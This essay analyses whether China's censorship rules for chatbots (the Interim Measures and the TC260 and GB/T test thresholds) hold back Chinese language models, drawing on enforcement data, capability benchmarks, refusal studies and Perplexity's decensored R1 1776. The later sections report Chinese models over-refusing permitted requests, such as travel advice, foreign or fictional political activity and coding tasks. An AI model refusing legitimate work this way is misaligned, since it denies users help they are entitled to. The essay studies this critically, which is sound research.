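# Do China's censorship rules hold back its language models?

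## What the rules require and how developers comply

Since 2023, China has required companies that offer an AI chatbot to the public on the mainland to keep its answers within the state's limits on political speech. The rule applies to the developers of the best-known Chinese language models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Baidu (Ernie). Several US analysts argued in 2023 that this censorship would help keep Chinese models behind American ones. People around the world have since started using DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and other observers cite these models as evidence that censorship holds them back little.

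"Competitiveness" can mean at least three things, and a censorship rule could harm one without harming the others. Capability is what a model can do, such as writing code, solving mathematics problems, and doing other work unrelated to politics. The speed and cost of reaching the market depend on how long a developer waits for a regulator and how much it spends on filtering and testing. Appeal abroad is whether people outside China want a model that refuses some questions or slants some of its answers.

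Comparing Chinese models with American ones does not settle whether censorship holds the Chinese models back. American companies have far more capital and computing power (Sheehan 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*), so Chinese models could trail for reasons unrelated to censorship, and censorship could be holding them back even if the gap is small. The right comparison is between a Chinese lab working under the rules and the same lab, with the same chips, staff and money, working without them. Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence has to be indirect. The lab without the rules would still restrict some content. American developers also limit violent or otherwise inappropriate material, partly to avoid lawsuits (Woo 2025, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, Wall Street Journal). Only the effects of the additional political restrictions should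 therefore be attributed to Chinese censorship.

Where developers apply censorship affects whether it remains when other people run the model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of development, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the developer shapes how it answers, including what it refuses. The company then usually runs the model behind a website or app, where it can add a service filter, separate software that blocks or deletes prompts and answers. Some companies also publish the model's weights, its trained parameters, for anyone to download. People who run such an open-weight model on their own machines avoid the service filter, but whatever the model learned in training remains unless someone modifies the model to remove it.

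### The Interim Measures

The main legal text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, issued it with six other ministries and agencies in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August.

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve ideals. Some of its more concrete prohibitions are political, including bans on inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, harming the nation's image, and undermining national unity. Others, such as the bans on obscenity and on promoting terrorism, are similar to rules in many other countries.

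Article 7 requires developers to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, get consent for personal information and take "effective measures" to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. It does not explicitly ban politically sensitive documents. The legal scholar Ge Chen nevertheless thinks the rules, taken together, require developers to keep such material out of training. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) endorses this view. The technical standards are less strict than Chen's reading of the rules.

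Before launch, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities (Article 17). In practice this covers public chatbots. After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter (Article 14). Where other statutes set no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order corrections, and in serious cases suspend the service.

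The exemption in Article 2 matters most for capability. The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, judged that this greatly lightened the burden on developers at the research stage and reassured businesses that wanted AI for internal work. A lab may therefore build an uncensored model in-house, or serve only foreign customers, without going through the filing. But the exemption probably helps a lab less if it wants to sell the same model at home, because pretraining is expensive, few companies would pay for it twice, and the test for a domestic launch also covers the pretraining data.

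### The test

The Measures contain no pass marks. TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, set them in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. Two state standards bodies, SAMR and SAC, then turned that document into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. The numerical thresholds are the same in both. Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard.

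Both documents list 31 risks. Eight fall under violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, and the remainder cover commercial wrongs, harm to individuals and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A developer preparing to file works through roughly these steps:

1. It samples each data source, such as a web domain or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must leave the source alone. It samples again after collecting, with the same limit.
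2. It filters all the training data. Human reviewers then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and there the bar is 98 percent.
3. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with no fewer than 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and updates it weekly.
4. It writes three banks of test questions and refreshes them, in general monthly. One, of at least 2,000 questions, probes all 31 risks. Another holds at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and another at least 500 it should answer.
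5. It puts at least 1,000 questions from the large bank to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks, whether people or software do the checking.
6. It draws at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones.

Suppose three models take steps 5 and 6 with the minimum number of questions. The example below applies the real thresholds to invented results.

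| | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers to 1,000 risk questions | at least 900 | 940 | 915 | 990 |
| Refusals of 300 forbidden questions | at least 285 | 291 | 264 | 300 |
| Refusals of 300 harmless questions | at most 15 | 9 | 2 | 42 |
| Result | | passes | fails | fails |

Model B clears the 90 percent mark but fails because it refuses only 88 percent of the forbidden questions. Model C refuses every forbidden question but fails because it also refuses 14 percent of the harmless ones. The obvious fix for B can easily produce a model like C. Post-training a model to refuse any question that mentions Tiananmen will catch more of the forbidden questions, but it will also block a tourist's question about when the square opens. Without the cap on refusing harmless questions, a model could get full marks by refusing everything.

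The bank of "harmless" questions must also cover political subjects, with at least 20 questions each on topics such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A model that refuses all questions about Chinese politics will therefore fail. Its answers must not harm the national image or involve any of the other listed risks. This pushes developers beyond refusals towards state-aligned answers, which address the question but repeat official positions or leave out what contradicts them.

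Both documents apply the 90 percent mark to the model's direct output, before any other software has processed it. As the rules are written, a developer therefore cannot pass by adding a strict filter to an unrestrained model. It has to train the restraint into the weights, and foreign users download those same weights if the company publishes the model.

The data thresholds are looser than Ge Chen's reading of the law would suggest. At least 96 percent of 4,000 items must pass, so up to 160 can fail. TC260-003 also had a stricter clause, which barred developers from training on any information that China's internet rules block. Taken literally, this would have ruled out Wikipedia, yet Woo reports that Chinese companies use foreign sites such as Wikipedia to stay competitive. The 2025 standard dropped the clause from its section on data sources.

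### Where developers apply the controls

Developers can act on the data, in post-training or at the service, and the large ones seem to do all three.

Much of the filtering of training data happens before developers start, because censors have already scrubbed the Chinese internet. Foreign pages are harder to filter. According to Woo, the developers of ChatGLM, another leading Chinese model, describe companies filtering out sensitive keywords and blacklisted pages. DeepSeek has added anomaly detection to its data collection and preprocessing, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a CAC progress report on an enforcement campaign. The stated purpose of the detection was to stop people from planting malicious samples that could covertly steer the model, so it is weak evidence of political filtering.

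DeepSeek offers better evidence on post-training. For *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu put political questions to four Chinese models in early 2024, both on the developers' own Chinese platforms, where available, and on Hugging Face, a US-based site for sharing and trying out models. DeepSeek's answers followed the party line in both places, which suggests that the control was in the model itself. The company's technical report is consistent with this. It describes collecting safety data on "various sensitive topics" and setting up a twenty-person group to write test cases, including reworded questions meant to trick the model. Later versions seem to be more tightly controlled. When the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, asked DeepSeek's R1 about territorial disputes in the South China Sea, it got a detailed answer that leaned toward the official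 position. The May 2025 update, R1-0528, gave less detail and defended China's position more emphatically, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

Alibaba's Qwen behaved differently in Yu's test. When asked whether people should escape punishment for mocking national leaders, the copy on Hugging Face called free expression a fundamental human right, while the copy on ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese platform, said it depended on the type of regime. On whether China has the rule of law, the ModelScope copy followed the official line but included nonsense such as "the rule of Frosty" and a stray Chinese expression for "tomato trade". This looks like censorship damaging an answer, though only on a political subject. The test was small (seven statements and a few open questions), and Qwen sometimes contradicted itself when Yu repeated a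 question in the same language, so single answers are weak evidence.

Service filters are the easiest control to see from outside. When DeepSeek's app first drew a mass audience abroad, in January 2025, users described watching the chatbot write an answer on a sensitive subject, then seeing it replaced a moment later by a line saying the question was beyond its scope. Most likely, the model had produced the answer and separate software then caught it. Xinhua reports that Alibaba has improved its keyword blocking and its matching of content against digital fingerprints of known violations. In September 2026 the CAC told Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to check their chatbots (Ernie, Qwen, Doubao and Yuanbao) and get better at recognising and blocking harmful material involving minors, the Guangdong news outlet 羊城派 reports in *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). The order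 shows that much of this filtering also serves purposes that have little to do with politics.

The controls on a company's own service also apply to users abroad. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots using accounts located in New York and set to simplified Chinese. When asked about the legitimacy of one-party rule or the current leadership, the chatbots repeated official rhetoric word for word.

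Woo reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. The researchers concluded that training accounts for some of the control but that much of it is added later. This is hard to reconcile with a standard that tests the model's direct output. Perhaps the CAC judges the finished service more than the standard implies, or perhaps developers publish weights that differ from the version they file. The share of censorship that comes from the weights rather than from filters probably also varies by company and version, since DeepSeek's weights have contained more of the party line than Qwen's did in 2024.

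### How strictly the CAC enforces the rules

The draft rules were much harsher than the final ones. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call this standard effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and large technology companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for the same thing. By July, developers no longer had to guarantee these qualities in training data, only to take effective measures to increase them. The final text also narrowed the rules' scope. The draft's definition of scope had named research and development alongside use, but the final text dropped research and development, as the comparison in Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*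 (2023) shows.

Singer and Sheehan attribute the retreat to China's weak economy, US export controls that threatened its supply of chips, and Chinese leaders' realization after ChatGPT that their companies were behind. They argue that the party loosens control over technology when it feels vulnerable and tightens it when it feels strong. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, signed the final Measures directly after the CAC, which they read as a sign that growth had become a higher priority relative to control.

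Filing was slow at first. Sheehan, who argues that regulation did not stop China from catching up, concedes that some companies waited several months for approval, and that others looked at the requirements and turned to industrial uses of AI instead. Regulators had a crude understanding of the technology in 2022, but they learned from years of meetings with developers, and Sheehan judges that enforcement became far more streamlined. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan see the increase as a sign that the CAC, whose teams had audited how models handled politically sensitive questions, was growing more confident that it could control what they produced.

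They also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less of a threat than social media, because a prohibited answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a viral post reaches millions. No official statement supports this conjecture, and a user can share a screenshot of a private answer. But it would help explain why the CAC accepts a test that tolerates a 10 percent failure rate.

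China has added more rules since late 2025. The national standard took effect in November 2025, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raised penalties from 1 January 2026 (Wang 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*). In December 2025, the CAC proposed rules for humanlike chatbots. Scientific American reported that the proposal would require the chatbots to espouse core socialist values and their makers to undergo security reviews. The final version took effect on 15 July 2026.

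The earlier TC260-003 told providers to take measures such as suspending service once a user entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets providers set the number. The American researchers who translated the 2025 standard doubt that regulators can fully enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

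Enforcement has also become more visible. In April 2026 the CAC opened a campaign against unfiled models, weak filtering, data poisoning and missing labels on AI-generated content. By early July, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, Xinhua reports. That total is a poor measure of political censorship because it also includes cases of fraud, pornography and paperwork violations. According to the same report, officials took down nine open-source datasets for breaking the rules. These removals are more relevant to model capability. Nine is a small number, but if such removals became common, they would affect the data used for pretraining.

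App stores help enforce the filing requirement. Huawei now checks for the filing when it reviews apps for its store, and in November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can submit generative AI declarations for apps they distribute in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

Approvals have meanwhile sped up. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 new filings for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counts 72 for March and April. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 133 for September and October, which brought the total to 1,245. Another 955 apps and features that call an already filed model had gone through a lighter registration with local offices.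 With so many services approved, the filing requirement is evidently no longer much of a barrier to entry. The burden on each service is harder to judge because the notices cover only approvals, not rejections or waiting times.

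## The 2023 argument and what happened next

In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that censorship would hold Chinese models back. Their essay was part of an American debate about regulation. A month earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate hearing that regulation might slow American industry enough for China or someone else to move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that Chinese models were years behind, and that Chinese developers already worked under heavier constraints, including censorship, than anything Washington was considering.

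### The argument premise by premise

The argument starts from the observation that a chatbot will write about any subject the user raises, while the list of subjects that can cause trouble in China is long and vague. The three authors gave the health of the economy, the war in Ukraine and the definition of "democracy" as examples. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

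They then argued that nobody understood the inside of a language model well enough to remove one subject without affecting related ones, so methods for limiting a model worked "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". Developers everywhere had to balance usefulness against the risk of a bad answer, but in China the penalty could be severe, which would push companies to block too much. The evidence for over-blocking was thin. Baidu's Ernie gave canned answers about Xi Jinping, and some users of XiaoIce, a chatbot spun out of Microsoft, said it had become less functional over time.

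Finally, they pointed to the April 2023 draft's requirement that training data be truthful, which could have been a serious burden in a field that depends on text scraped from the web. They concluded that Beijing's strict regulation of language models "could prove a real impediment" to the country's AI companies and scientists.

That conclusion is hedged, and censorship was only one of the causes the essay gave. Of the Chinese models the authors had examined, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese-made ones. Chinese labs relied on research published abroad, and a weak economy was pushing startups to base themselves overseas. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Toner worked, mentioned the reliance on American research in its summary of the essay but left out censorship.

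Some of the argument's premises have held up better than others. The one about training data became much weaker within two months, when the CAC softened the draft. Over-blocking is still possible, but the official test limits how many harmless questions a model may refuse, which penalises the excessive caution that the authors expected. The list of forbidden subjects is still as long and vague as it was.

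In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from the same month, Ding predicted part of this. He said that Beijing often softens its drafts and probably would again, but he expected controlling outputs to remain a burden. Because training could never stop every bad answer, he said, Chinese companies would need another layer of censorship after the model responded, which OpenAI did not need. He thought some companies would avoid the problem by selling software to businesses, as some later did.

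### Disagreement and restatement

Marianne Lu, a Stanford undergraduate, made an early reply in *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, a late 2023 commentary in the South China Morning Post. Lu argued that censorship constrains only public chatbots, while most of the economic and military gains would come from industrial models. Her example was a Huawei system that monitors camera feeds in coal mines for faults, a task that involves no political speech. Employees of Chinese technology companies told her they did not find the rules especially burdensome. She expected shortages of advanced chips and the departure of top researchers to hold China back more than censorship would.

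Her conclusion has held up better than her reasoning. The models that later changed minds abroad came from DeepSeek and Moonshot. They were general-purpose models behind public chatbots, the kind she had conceded were subject to censorship.

The pessimistic view was still respectable a year later. In July 2024, Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* suggested that the demands of China's political system might help the US in the AI race more than US chip restrictions do. It argued that removing political material from training data slows training, and that guardrails take up staff time and computing power that could otherwise go into improving the model. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the CAC wanted companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the minimum in the written standard.

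The point about computing power looks weak. If each answer ran to 1,000 words, 70,000 questions would produce 70 million words, less than 0.01% of the trillions used to pretrain a large model. Even if a developer ran the test many times, the total would be small. Staff time and months of waiting are more plausible burdens, especially for a startup.

### DeepSeek changes the debate

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025. US technology stocks then lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described R1 as an efficient, near-frontier model that had surprised the world.

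The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. R1 scored 139, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and 134 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days after R1, scored 141. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

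In their 2023 essay, Toner, Xiao and Ding reported that Chinese researchers they spoke to put their own models at least two or three years behind. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by more than 14. So either the gap closed quickly or it was never as wide as those researchers thought. In the interview, Ding gave a lower figure than the essay's, saying that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. The essay's more cautious claim, that China did not look poised to surge ahead, held up better, since every model that set a new high on the index over those three years was American.

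### How large is the gap in 2026?

Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models count the time since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese one. The result depends heavily on the choice of tests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving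 a task.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of completing, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model scored about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI's results may differ because it included private tests, while developers can tune a model to public ones. V4 Pro scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI is a US government body and could be biased against a Chinese model, but it fixed its list of tests in advance. DeepSeek also conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign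 Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

Opinion shifted again in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public American models in a test of front-end coding, the building of the visible part of websites and apps. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results of joint tests by the British and American government institutes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so in about 20 cases.

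Refusals cannot explain that shortfall. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 seems to have been worse at this kind of work, which is unlike anything the CAC tests for.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) tried to measure K3's overall lag by comparing a provisional score on Epoch AI's index with a score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to short coding jobs and tasks for AI agents. The two indices gave quite different estimates of the lag.

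| Date | Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | best available at each point | Epoch AI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, nine benchmarks | about 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own benchmarks, as read by CAISI | about 2 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

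I put most weight on the broad measures that include private tests, which suggest a gap of roughly four to eight months in the spring and summer of 2026.

Newer estimates are harder to interpret. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. China Daily is a state newspaper, though the figure is Bloomberg's. Stanford's AI Index had already found a gap of 2.7 percent in March (Caixin Global, 2026). The two series evidently measure different things, and neither shows how long it would take to close the last 3 percent. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

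All these figures rely on release dates, so they reflect both what a lab can build and how quickly it can release it. A Chinese lab that holds a model back for approval looks less capable than it is. Delays also make American labs look less capable, and scaling01 suggests that accounting for their more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the estimated gap.

### Sheehan's case, and the lesson both sides draw

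By 2026 China's progress had become an argument for regulation. In May President Trump called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version in June, with voluntary government testing of new models. Sheehan responded that China had operated the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules for four years and had largely caught up in that time.

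He thinks policy matters much less than talent, capital and computing power, and that Beijing limited the damage by issuing narrow rules quickly and leaving the details to technical standards that companies helped write. He does not say that the rules helped, and he concedes that they delayed some firms and drove others out of generative AI. His evidence is therefore consistent with real harm that was small compared with everything else, but not with crippling harm.

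Sheehan's view of China is the opposite of the one in the 2023 argument, but both lead to the same advice for Washington. The 2023 argument was that the United States could safely regulate AI because China was far behind and constrained by its own rules. Sheehan's argument in 2026 was that the United States could safely regulate because China's rules had not stopped it from catching up. Neither argument needed or included a careful estimate of how much censorship holds back China's models.

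### Why the gap does not reveal the cost

The eight-month gap that CAISI measured between DeepSeek and the Americans doesn't show how much of the delay came from censorship. If DeepSeek would have been five months behind in April 2026 without political censorship, the rules account for three of the eight months, but if a shortage of chips alone caused the whole gap, they account for none. The narrowing since 2023 is just as ambiguous, because anything that helped Chinese labs over those years could have hidden a slowdown caused by the rules.

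Several things did help. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, according to Sheehan. Chinese labs also stretched scarce computing power, for instance by designing models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, as Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Some labs also obtained restricted chips. US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia processors, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

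Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, complicates the question most because it could mask harm done by censorship. If filtering had left a Chinese model with poorer training data, answers from an American model trained without those filters could make up some of the loss, though how much is unknown. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of collecting millions of exchanges with its models for this purpose. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that the practice could also undercut US chip restrictions. Chan thinks distillation improves models only to a limited extent and cannot fully explain China's progress, since American researchers recognise real innovations in the Chinese labs' published work.

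The home market may have helped too. ChatGPT and Claude are not available to the mainland public, so Chinese developers can win users there without facing their strongest foreign competitors. The filing system helps keep foreign chatbots out. The same rules may therefore have hindered Chinese companies while protecting them from foreign competition, although fierce competition among Chinese companies probably limits the benefit.

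The remaining gap doesn't prove that censorship does harm either, because money and chips could account for all of it. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, by Chan's figures. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

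Recent delays also point to causes other than censorship. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts access to computing power overseas, and Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access. Nobody quoted in the article blamed censorship, but this is weak evidence, because people explaining a new delay will naturally name what has just changed, and the censorship rules have been in place since 2023.

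The crackdown could in principle reveal harm from censorship that distillation had been hiding. If Chinese models now fall behind faster than their loss of computing power would predict, poor training data would be one possible reason. But its effect would be hard to isolate, because the chip rule arrived at almost the same time and distillation supplied far more than whatever the censors had removed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips and distillation. Even a clean measurement of the homegrown part would combine the effects of censorship with those of the shortage of domestic chips.

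Unless Chinese labs would be ahead of American ones without the rules, censorship cannot have set them back by more than the gap between them, which was about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests and about five months for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. The effect is likely to be well below that, because Chinese labs have so much less money and computing power that they would probably trail anyway.

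## Does censorship make the models less capable?

Censorship could weaken a model at ordinary work in three ways. A model trained to refuse political questions might refuse harmless ones too. The post-training that teaches it to refuse might damage other skills, such as mathematics or coding. And a developer that removes sensitive documents from the pretraining data, or collects that data from a censored internet, might end up with a model that knows less and reasons worse.

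### Do refusals spread beyond politics?

The official test limits how many harmless questions a model may refuse, but a model can pass it and still be overcautious in everyday use. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in up to 100 separate conversations each. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

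BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the questions it was asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

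Thirty of the 145 questions were less sensitive, on subjects that the researchers could look up on Baidu's censored search engine. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these. If the Chinese models were just weaker or more prone to refuse questions of any kind, the gap should have been about as large on these 30 questions as on the other 115, so the refusals seem fairly well targeted at sensitive subjects. Yu similarly judged in early 2024 that the best Chinese chatbots were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

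Even the 30 easier questions were about China, though, so they are weak evidence about code or mathematics. Pan and Xu do report one clear case of spillover, in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. They also warn that their study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, but it also came out of academia, which could explain the difference just as well.

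Three of those four Chinese models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They paired 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. For each set, they calculated how much more often four Chinese models refused than four American ones, then subtracted the non-political gap from the political one. A result near zero would mean that any extra caution in the Chinese models was general, and a large positive result would mean that it was mostly about politics.

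The difference between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points, but eight models are too few to support a firm conclusion. There are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of those splits give a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changes the difference to −0.9 points. This comparison therefore doesn't establish whether the Chinese models' extra caution extends beyond politics.

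Their other experiment is more informative because it compares each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Where the request is set | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
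| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. General caution cannot explain a 62-point difference between otherwise identical requests. Liu and colleagues stress that their experiment cannot separate the effect of regulation, the most obvious explanation, from the effects of training data, design and alignment choices, which also vary with a model's origin. American models were also more likely to refuse when the request was about China.

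The lower two rows matter more for capability. Chinese models refused about a quarter of the requests about politics in other countries or invented places, which American models almost never refused. These refusals are over-blocking, though still on political subjects. The Chinese models may also over-block outside politics. When requests concerned apolitical activities, they were 8 percentage points more likely to refuse if the user wanted help organising people, while the American models showed no such effect. But the experiment included only 12 apolitical prompts, so a handful of refusals could account for the difference.

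The Chinese models seem to understand the requests they refuse. They refused 42 percent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. When asked instead to classify such requests in Chinese, three of the four models recognised 95 percent of them as not involving organising. The fourth, Doubao, sometimes refused even to classify requests about organising in China.

Refusals can also block coding work when the software has a political purpose. In May 2026 the US defence contractor Booz Allen asked five models to write software for mock US government tasks that Beijing would oppose, such as a whistleblowing platform for Chinese dissidents. MiniMax M2.5 refused 80 percent of these tasks, Qwen3-Coder 54 percent, Kimi K2.5 32 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 8 percent, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Claude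 Opus 4.6 refused 2 percent. All four Chinese companies work under the same rules, so the wide range suggests that developers have a lot of room to decide how broadly their models refuse.

### What decensored models show

A decensored model is a Chinese open-weight model that someone outside the company that made it has modified to stop refusing political questions or slanting its answers to them. If the original post-training had suppressed the model's general ability, removing the censorship might restore some of that ability.

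The best-known attempt to remove the censorship came in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Perplexity, an American AI search company, had experts identify about 300 topics that China censors. It collected 40,000 prompts on those topics, produced a factual answer to each with reasoning in R1's style, and trained R1 further on the results. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the original R1 censored about 85 percent of 1,000 test prompts on often-censored subjects, while the modified model, R1 1776, censored none.

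Decensoring hardly changed the model's other abilities. On tests of general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension (DROP) and mathematics (MATH-500), the original and decensored versions scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for high-school students, they were about one percentage point apart, which is less than one of the 30 problems in the 2024 papers. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page accompanying the model, concludes that decensoring had no impact on its core reasoning.

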